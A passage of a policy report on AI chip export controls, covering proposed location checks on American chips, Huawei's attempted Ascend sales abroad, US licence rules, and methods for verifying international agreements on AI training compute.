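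Under ITAR, a satellite operator faced paperwork, delay and possible refusal before it received anything, but the satellite itself worked like any other. With a mandated feature such as a location check, the buyer would already have permission to own the chip and would worry about what happened afterwards.

Operators could also buy European satellites, which performed about as well as American ones and did not require customers to rewrite years of software. They were closer to the 7% case in the example than the 24.5% one, so even a modest fear of an American veto could change their decision. American AI chips are harder to replace today, but if Huawei closes the gap, the satellite case will become a better guide to what chip buyers would do.

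The location of the alternative supplier matters too. Washington could in principle have asked France, an ally, to adopt similar rules, but it has no such option with China. Congress eventually allowed the government to loosen the satellite controls, and in 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list, although the ban on exporting them to China remained.

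### Evidence from American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva, measures the cost of a different kind of control. It examines American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to US export controls, using records of who supplies whom to compare them with companies the controls had not affected.

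The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than expected after the controls were announced, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing then declined. The researchers found no sign that the companies offset the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

The affected suppliers also became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. They may have feared that those customers would be covered next, or decided that checking each one was too expensive. A location mandate could also cut off buyers it was not aimed at if a distributor decided to avoid a whole country instead of answering for every missing signal.

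The study is about denied sales, so it gives little indication of how many buyers would leave because of a mandated feature. American law blocked sales to the targeted Chinese companies unless the supplier obtained a licence, so those companies were not choosing a rival over an American product. With a location check, the sale remains legal, and the supplier loses only the customers who object enough to leave. Applying the study's $130 billion to the Chip Security Act would mean assuming that every affected customer left.

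Share prices also reflect what investors expected, which may have included further American controls or Chinese retaliation. The falls in profits and employment are firmer evidence of harm to the suppliers. The study supports part of the industry's case against tracking, that companies do not easily replace lost Chinese customers, but it does not show whether tracking would cause them to lose any.

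## Are buyers in other countries turning to Chinese chips?

If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, most of the buyers who have to accept location checks will be in South-East Asia, the Gulf, Latin America, Europe and other places outside the United States and China. The Act would not cover chips that stay in the United States, and American rules already keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. Buyers elsewhere can still get the best American chips, though some need a licence, and they might choose Huawei's instead if the conditions on American chips become too unpleasant.

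These buyers are a small part of the market, since five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. But smugglers move chips through some of their countries, so a location rule has to work there to be of much use.

### What Huawei has offered abroad

By late August 2026, Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). In 2025 it offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia. These were all its second-best model, because it was making too few of its best chip, the 910C, to export any.

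The Egyptian government invited bids to build AI data centres, and Huawei proposed using 1,408 of its Ascend 950-series chips to train models and another 600 chips, either 950-series or the older 910B, in two clusters that would run finished models. It planned to complete the work in 12 months. The data centres would be used by the military, for surveillance and by other parts of the government, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi Jinping visited Cairo.

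Stan estimates that the whole order has roughly the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia chips. It would take little more than 0.1% of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so Huawei could fill it even during a severe shortage if the sale mattered enough politically. The sale may matter that much, because the Straits Times reports that Huawei is leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology.

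Malaysia is considering a larger purchase. In early September the government was leaning towards Huawei chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* calls it the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones.

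That description was premature. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government was evaluating the 910C but had not announced a supplier, and that the number of chips was unclear. If Malaysia spent the whole budget on Huawei's CloudMatrix systems at $8.2 million each, it would get about 60, with 23,000 chips in total. The actual number would probably be much smaller, because the project also needs buildings, electricity and staff.

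In Latin America, Huawei may rent out its chips instead of selling them. In *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, Patrick (2026) reports that Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business in the region, confirmed that the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in its cloud services there. Chen gave no timeline and said the Ascend 950 family was still in the early stages of deployment in China. A Brazilian company could use such a service without importing a chip or learning to maintain one, so Huawei might win customers who would never buy its hardware.

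The table shows how far each case had gone when it was last reported. None had produced a signed contract or a working installation.

| Place | What Huawei proposed | Size | Stage | Last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | Sale of its second-best chip | A couple of thousand chips, including offers in South-East Asia | Offer, with no completed deal | August 2026 |
| South Korea | 950 chips, promoted at an event in 2025 | Not given | Marketing | August 2026 |
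| Latin America | 950 chips in Huawei's own cloud | Not given | Internal study | June 2026 |
| Egypt | Data centres for the government | 2,008 chips | Bid | August 2026 |
| Malaysia | 910C chips for a national AI project | Not disclosed | Government evaluation | September 2026 |

### Why Huawei has sold so little

Huawei has few chips to spare, and in September it postponed selling them worldwide because it could not meet demand in China. A foreign government would have to wait behind Chinese customers unless Huawei or Beijing gave it priority.

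Software is a bigger obstacle for buyers that want to train models than for those that only want to run them. Malaysia could run DeepSeek's V4, which already works on the Ascend 950, without writing many kernels. Egypt also wants to train models, which even DeepSeek found difficult on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers. Both countries would probably struggle to find local engineers who know CANN, and would depend on Huawei for repairs and updates much as Nvidia's customers depend on Nvidia.

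American law adds a risk that Chinese buyers mostly do not face. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on General Prohibition 10, a rule that forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, use or service an item covered by US export controls if they know that it is connected to a violation. BIS applied the rule to Huawei's chips in several steps:

1. A foundry that makes an Ascend chip uses American tools or technology.
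2. The foreign direct product rules therefore cover the chip, even if no American company touched it.
3. Making the chip for Huawei required a US licence, which the foundry probably did not have.
4. Anyone who knowingly uses the chip may therefore be breaking US law too, in any country.

The guidance also makes it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance, because BIS has published why it thinks the chips are unlawful. Penalties can include fines, prison and the loss of access to American exports. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated its rules, then changed the announcement to a warning about the risks. China's commerce ministry replied that companies that help enforce the American measures could be violating Chinese law.

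The guidance named the 910C. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, pointed out that Malaysia's plan would therefore go against a warning about the chips it was considering. The 950DT offered to Egypt is newer, but the same reasoning would apply because SMIC also uses American tools.

This deters buyers more when they have more to lose. BIS cannot easily punish a foreign ministry that buys nothing from the United States. Telekom Malaysia is more exposed if it also wants Nvidia chips for its commercial customers, because those chips have needed an American licence since November and officials could refuse to grant one.

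### The American licence rule of November 2026

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, even outside China. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Chinese companies could still rent the chips from foreign owners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called renting through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import them.

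A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November was meant to close this route. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). An H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and

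12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips.

At $30,000 each, 758 H200s would cost about $23 million. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000 because of its 4-bit speed, so reaching the same threshold would take about 222 of them, which is roughly three server racks. Either purchase would be small for a leading AI developer.

A company can't avoid the rule simply by spreading the chips over several sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as a single system. The rule also covers chips whose use changes after export. If a Singaporean company bought 1,000 H200s for local customers and later wanted to rent them all to a Chinese one, it would need a licence. Data centres that already provide this much power to Chinese-owned companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

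The rule's other main part affects more of the buyers who might turn to Huawei. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because American officials see a "higher-than-normal risk" of smuggling there. It also restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including Egypt and the Gulf states. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five newly listed countries if the required monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

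An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get Nvidia chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The exemption makes sense if officials trust American companies more than local ones to prevent smuggling. But it puts most of the burden on local companies and governments, which have the strongest reasons to want computing power that the US government does not control.

Those buyers have also seen American policy change repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports, as Miller & Chevalier describe. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally scrap it until November 2026. In the meantime, a company planning a data centre in Malaysia could not have known what requirements it would have to meet to buy chips for it.

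The new rule may cast doubt on past business. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centres with Chinese clients, so some owners may worry about penalties for contracts they thought were legal. Commerce also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could restrict imports from them. Each of these uncertainties makes buyers think Washington is more likely to cut them off one day. Buyers who already fear that have more reason to object to a location check.

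### Nvidia's own conditions

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips, and those records are used in BIS audits, according to Stanciuc. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 as a free service for managing large numbers of chips. It shows where the chips are, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, which is less than 2% of the number Nvidia makes in a year.

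In August 2025 Nvidia argued against built-in government controls but defended optional software that customers control. It now requires its neocloud customers abroad to use Fleet Intelligence, although the law does not. A neocloud that objects could turn to AMD, unless AMD sets a similar condition. American export rules put AMD's MI325X in the same performance class as Nvidia's H200 (Federal Register, 2026). The Chip Security Act would apply to both companies, so a buyer who wanted to avoid its requirements would have to look for a supplier outside the United States.

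Nvidia has also told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. A company that loses partner status can presumably still find Nvidia chips through resellers, but the revenue condition could force it to give up clients.

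The tool will be most useful for clearing honest companies. Smugglers have no reason to install it, although not having it could attract an inspector. Nvidia's chief executive accepts that the software is not enough. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that governments and industry would have to work together.

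One early reaction suggests that some suppliers care more about licences than about tracking. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a regional base in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks, and risked "vilifying an entire region". But if Fleet Intelligence helped customers get approval, he said, "By all means, we're going to do it." Rudometkin sells these servers, so he has more reason to accept the tool than a government that would have to run secret work on them.

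### What would show that buyers are switching?

If a buyer cancelled an Nvidia order, blamed the location tool and bought Huawei's Ascend chips instead, that would be good evidence that tracking drives buyers to Chinese suppliers. A Huawei contract alone would be weaker evidence, because the buyer might have failed to get an American licence, received a generous loan from China, or wanted to please Beijing. The clearest sign would be a public tender that excluded chips able to report their location to a foreign government, because the buyer would be rejecting the feature itself, whatever the price.

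None of the reported cases fits these descriptions. Malaysia and Egypt were considering Huawei before BIS issued its November rule and before Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory, so neither measure can have prompted their interest. Malaysia's stated aim is to protect national data and keep sensitive government information inside the country. Local data centres using Nvidia chips could also do that, though officials may have wider worries about relying on American technology. In Egypt, the State Department's attempt to organise a rival bid suggests that the country was still open to American chips.

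It is also too early to conclude much from the lack of reaction to Nvidia's requirement. Nvidia announced it less than a week before the Senate deal on the Chip Security Act, and large buyers order chips months in advance. Even a buyer determined to leave Nvidia would struggle to find enough Ascend chips. Resentment could build for a year or two before it affected sales figures.

When those figures appear, the ones from South-East Asia will be a poor guide to the effect of tracking, because neoclouds there also face the new licence rule. Neoclouds in Europe or Japan would provide a better test, because most of them have to accept Fleet Intelligence but do not need a licence for every shipment. If they cut their Nvidia orders while American neoclouds, which are exempt from the requirement, kept buying, tracking would be a likely cause. Nvidia's limit on Chinese revenue would still complicate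 the comparison for companies with many Chinese clients.

### Where Chinese companies could go

The November rule may affect Huawei's exports indirectly, by pushing Chinese companies that rent chips abroad to use computing power in China instead. IFP projected that Chinese companies would be renting about one million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2026. Huawei cannot quickly replace that many. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, would provide about 83,000 H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, or about a twelfth of the projected total.

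Some companies will try to keep renting from foreign data centres, which can apply for licences or stay below the threshold. But providing a million H100-equivalents would take more than 1,300 separate, unlinked data centres with 758 H200s each. Renting small amounts from many places could work for serving users, but not for training a leading model.

The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, which online shops and social media companies run on a large scale. A company such as ByteDance could keep that work abroad and reserve more of its chips in China for language models. The exemption could be hard to enforce, because Fleet Intelligence can show an auditor that a chip is in Johor, but the location does not reveal whether the chip is recommending videos or training a chatbot.

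Chinese developers may also be able to use data centres inside the United States, because the rule controls exports and transfers abroad. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would clarify when foreign customers' use of computers in the United States falls under export controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Relying on American data centres would be a considerable risk for Chinese developers, since American officials could watch them more closely and Congress could end their access at any time.

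Domestic clouds and Huawei will have to meet the remaining Chinese demand. That would make exports even harder to justify, except for small orders with diplomatic value. Foreign data centres that lose Chinese clients will have Nvidia chips to rent to others. If they have to cut their prices, a Malaysian company that might have waited for Huawei could get better computing power sooner, with a location check included.

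## What can controls still achieve once another supplier exists?

How much Huawei's chips weaken a control depends on the control's purpose. A government may want to catch smugglers, slow down a rival country, or stop anyone from secretly training a dangerous model. A few million chips that the control doesn't cover make little difference to efforts to catch smugglers, but they could defeat an attempt to prevent secret training.

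### The same gap under three aims

Suppose the world has 40 million H100-equivalents and outside suppliers made 5% of them. The gap in coverage is

40 million × 0.05 = 2 million H100-equivalents.

These numbers are illustrative but realistic. Epoch AI estimates that total sales reached roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone should add 23 million in 2026. Chinese-designed chips could approach 2 million in total, counting Huawei's 880,000 for this year, its older chips and those of other Chinese designers.

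Failing to cover Chinese chips matters little for catching smugglers, because the chips they bring into China are American, while Huawei's Ascend chips are legal there. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. Stopping half of that would have kept 330,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese buyers, more than a third of Huawei's output this year. Few of those buyers could have found a replacement quickly, because Huawei is sold out.

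If the goal is to slow a rival, the ratio between the two sides' chips matters. If the rival had only the 2 million uncovered chips and everyone else had the other 38 million, the lead would be 19 to 1. If outside suppliers then made another 2 million for the rival, the lead would fall to 9.5 to 1, which would halve the control's effect but still leave the rival far behind. The real American lead is smaller because China also has Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1.

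Preventing secret training is harder, since one uncovered cluster may be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training runs above a fixed size, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training achieves 40% of that speed, 2 million H100-equivalents perform 8 × 10^20 a second, and the largest of those limits takes

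10^27 ÷ (8 × 10^20) = 1.25 million seconds,

or about two weeks. A limit of 10^25 takes three and a half hours.

No single developer would own all 2 million chips, and a data centre that the control does not cover may still be visible. Epoch AI, for example, has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. But Chinese chips can contribute to training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, although Huawei has not specified whether this included the expensive first stage.

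Researchers disagree about how completely the controls must cover the chip supply. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that governing the most powerful models may be enough, because whoever has the most computing power will have the best models and can use them to defend against weaker ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, so the limit has to fall over time. If some capabilities stay dangerous however good the defenders' models are, 2 million chips outside the controls are too many.

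### Tightening the supplies Chinese chipmakers still need

Allied governments can shrink the gap by withholding supplies that Chinese factories cannot yet replace, above all HBM and certain machines and chemicals. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants the rules on critical chipmaking tools to cover all of China instead of named factories. Its main evidence is that the countrywide ban on extreme ultraviolet machines has held, while narrower rules let China buy many immersion machines.

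In the example, cutting the uncovered stock to 1 million chips would raise the lead over the rival from 19:1 to 38:1, but those chips could still complete a training run of 10^27 operations in only a month. Denial can therefore slow a rival considerably, but it does very little to prevent secret training unless it reduces Chinese production almost to zero.

The best argument against denial is that it speeds up China's move to self-sufficiency. A Chinese factory that can buy a good Japanese tool has little reason to test a worse domestic one. If it can't get the Japanese tool, it buys from the domestic toolmaker and helps find the tool's faults.

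Supporters of denial can reply that Beijing had already chosen self-sufficiency. The House committee traces the policy to the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 and the national AI strategy of 2017, both of which predate Washington's restrictions on Huawei. The Institute for Security and Technology also concluded in February 2026 that relaxing the controls to allow H200 sales did not appear to be altering China's push for its own chips.

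This reply shows that forgoing controls would not change Beijing's aim, but imposing them could still help China reach it sooner. For memory, that risk looks worth taking for now because the shortage reduces Huawei's output so much. It will look less worthwhile as Chinese memory production grows, which Epoch AI expects to continue through 2030.

### Selling more to keep buyers dependent

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued for selling more chips. In May 2026 he said Chinese chip companies were "flourishing in our absence" and exporting their technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. He told the Senate in December testimony that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He added that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than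 any other country.

One argument for selling Nvidia chips to China is that developers who have plenty of them keep writing for CUDA and have little reason to help Huawei improve. Selling also lets Washington threaten to cut off the supply. But Huang overstated Huawei's position in the market, because the company could not meet demand in China and had completed no sales of AI chips abroad by late August.

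The main objection to selling chips to China is that sales would strengthen it far more than they would make it dependent on American chips. McGuire calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. Approving the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, would cut that ratio to less than four. The House committee adds that making chips for China uses scarce memory and packaging capacity that American buyers want.

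Beijing can also prevent the dependence on foreign chips that is supposed to justify selling them to China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, officials have reportedly made some import approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips in a "70:30" ratio. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese suppliers are under pressure to cover up to 80% of domestic demand. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as saying, "The purpose of importing is to catch up better."

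Advocates of selling chips to China could answer that Beijing is limiting imports as a bargaining tactic. McGuire, who opposes the sales, thought in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the H200, a better chip, and Beijing kept most of those out too. Either Beijing was waiting for the still better Blackwell chips, or industrial policy mattered more than McGuire thought.

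The SCALE Act, a bill that the House committee supports, would tie export limits to what China can already produce at scale. This would reduce the harm from sales but also remove most of their benefit, because American companies could sell only the kinds of chips that Chinese buyers could increasingly get at home.

Selling Nvidia chips to China also doesn't reduce the number of chips without location checks, as long as Huawei can sell everything it makes. If Nvidia sold China another million chips with location checks, the world would have 41 million chips, and 2 million would still lack the checks.

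Congress is unlikely to allow large sales to China. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, said the door to China "must be slammed shut", and his Democratic counterpart, Elizabeth Warren, accused Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, of lying to justify the sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The case for selling to countries such as Malaysia and Egypt is stronger, because their governments want computing power and are not restricting Nvidia's chips to protect a domestic rival.

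### Features that buyers can inspect

In those countries, the United States could make a mandated feature less likely to drive buyers away by letting them check how it works. The maker would publish the source code of the chip's firmware. A buyer's engineers could compile that code and compare its digital fingerprint with the one the chip reports. An independent body, not Nvidia or the US government, could run the location servers and tell officials only whether each chip had passed its location check.

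The feature would also have no remote off-switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the opposite design, in which a chip holds a certificate that a regulator must keep renewing, and slows down or stops if the certificate expires. Leaving out the off-switch removes the outcome buyers have most reason to fear. It also means the regulator can use only inspections, fines and refused licences against an owner who breaks the rules.

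Chip owners may accept a control more readily if it is useful to them. A location check could help a company trace a stolen server, much as people trace stolen phones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some of the security functions needed for verification are already common in AI chips because they protect customers from hackers.

But publishing the firmware does not show a buyer what is in the circuits. A dishonest chip could report the right fingerprint while running something else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Such an attacker could alter the design or swap a die during packaging, and a software update could not repair either. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled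 Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes a separate security processor in a tamper-proof case, with a fully open design that can withstand attacks by governments.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification. Every message would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A secret weakness in one would then be useless without a matching weakness in the other. But either bloc could stop the chip by making its own processor produce a different output, which brings back a kind of off-switch.

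They also propose taking random samples of finished devices for detailed testing. If inspectors test one device in 1,000, the chance that they pick at least one from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices is

1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%.

The chance that sampling finds at least one sabotaged device is almost 100% if 10,000 have been sabotaged, but only 1% if ten have. Sampling can therefore reassure a government that fears mass sabotage, but not one that worries about a single machine in its defence ministry.

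Better features might keep foreign buyers with Nvidia, but they would not add location checks to Huawei's Ascend chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism could stop a country with its own chip industry from making chips without the agreed protections.

### Bringing Chinese chipmakers in by agreement

The Chinese government can compel Huawei and SMIC to comply with controls, which the US government cannot do. Under an agreement, China and the United States would each require their chipmakers to register their factories and chips, and each side would check the other. A few companies also dominate China's chip industry, so adding them to the register would cover most of the world's remaining production.

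Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking such an agreement into three problems: tracking new chips, preventing forbidden work on monitored chips, and finding hidden chips. They think tracking new chips is solvable because so few companies make advanced processors, HBM and lithography machines, and they propose shutting down any factory that inspectors could not track. That solution depends on China taking part, since nobody else can shut down SMIC.

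#### Checking known data centres without special chips

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks for monitoring known data centres: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Only the first depends on what is inside the chip. Inspectors could fit some kinds of taps and sensors to existing Ascend or Nvidia chips, even if one side did not trust the chips' maker.

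Cankaya and colleagues have designed a network tap for this purpose. It would work as follows:

1. The tap sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world.
2. It computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of all the data that passes through.
3. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility.
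5. That facility repeats the declared work and checks that the results match.

Optical splitters let the owner see exactly what the inspector receives, so the two sides do not need a processor that both trust. If the owner has misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 hashes gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months.

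The network tap is meant to make it infeasible for a data centre to secretly send out the results of forbidden work through its cables. It cannot stop the data centre from doing the work, and someone would still have to guard the building against hidden radios or people carrying out disks.

Power meters could add some evidence, because every calculation uses energy. But an operator can do more calculations with the same energy by choosing a more efficient number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in tests on Nvidia's A100 that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden work. The limit became much tighter when the inspector could also take steps such as re-running the declared work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tries to recognise training from low-cost performance readings. Readings from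 the chips themselves are less useful against a determined cheat, because the cheat controls the chips.

None of these technical methods is ready for a treaty. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. States could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews much sooner, but no one knows how well these would work where a government can punish staff who talk.

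#### Finding hidden data centres

The table compares how fast a hidden cluster could train a model with how easily outsiders could find it. The training times assume 40% of an H100's peak speed, as before. The last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents in one place | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^27 operations | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 10 months | Probably, though the owner might manage to conceal it |
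| 10,000 | 1 month | 8 years | Usually, from its large cooling equipment, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 10 months | 79 years | With difficulty, because its cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 100 | 8 years | 790 years | Hardly ever, because it fits in a 12-metre container |

An agreement that bans only runs of 10^27 operations therefore looks far easier to verify than one that bans runs of 10^25. The figure for 10,000 comes from a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Preventing people from running an existing dangerous model would be even harder, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that monitoring could give high confidence about such use only if it covered nearly all relevant clusters.

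#### Would China agree, and stay?

Even a well-verified agreement could collapse if one side left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is difficult to make shared export controls hold up if a country later decides to break them. China could join an agreement, obtain foreign memory and tools, and then expel the inspectors.

Inspections would still have some value in that case. The other side would know how many chips China had and where they had been, and expelling the inspectors would be a warning. Allies could also supply the memory in instalments, so China would lose future deliveries if it left.

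Chinese leaders have emphasised independence in chips. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for a system of AI hardware and software that China completely controls. Neither that goal nor Wei's remark about catching up settles whether China would accept inspectors. Beijing's complaints about the H20 show that it objects to American tracking of chips in China. An agreement that also let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would be a different offer, but Washington might find it just as hard to accept.

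### How denial can undermine an agreement

Denying supplies to Chinese companies gives them a reason to hide the facts that inspectors would need. Huawei has not said who makes the memory in its newest chips. If it named the factory, Washington could add that factory to the Entity List and ask allies to stop supplying it. A register of Chinese chip factories would help with verification, but Washington could also use it to choose targets for sanctions. American officials could promise not to, but Chinese officials might not trust that promise because US export policy has changed several times since 2022.

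Refusing to sell to China also uses up bargaining power. The controls get their force from China's dependence on American companies, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that extra controls may shorten the period of dependence. While Huawei is short of HBM, foreign supplies would be a valuable reward for accepting inspections, but the same offer will be worth much less once CXMT can supply enough.

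China would have less reason to negotiate if it could already buy everything it wanted. Export controls create the shortage that makes an offer to ease them attractive, and they limit the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find. Allied governments could therefore pair controls with an offer, stating in advance which restrictions they would lift in return for which inspections. The measures before Congress in December would tighten controls on both chips and chipmaking tools. If they become law without such an offer, Chinese chipmakers will have a strong incentive to replace foreign suppliers and little reason to accept inspections.
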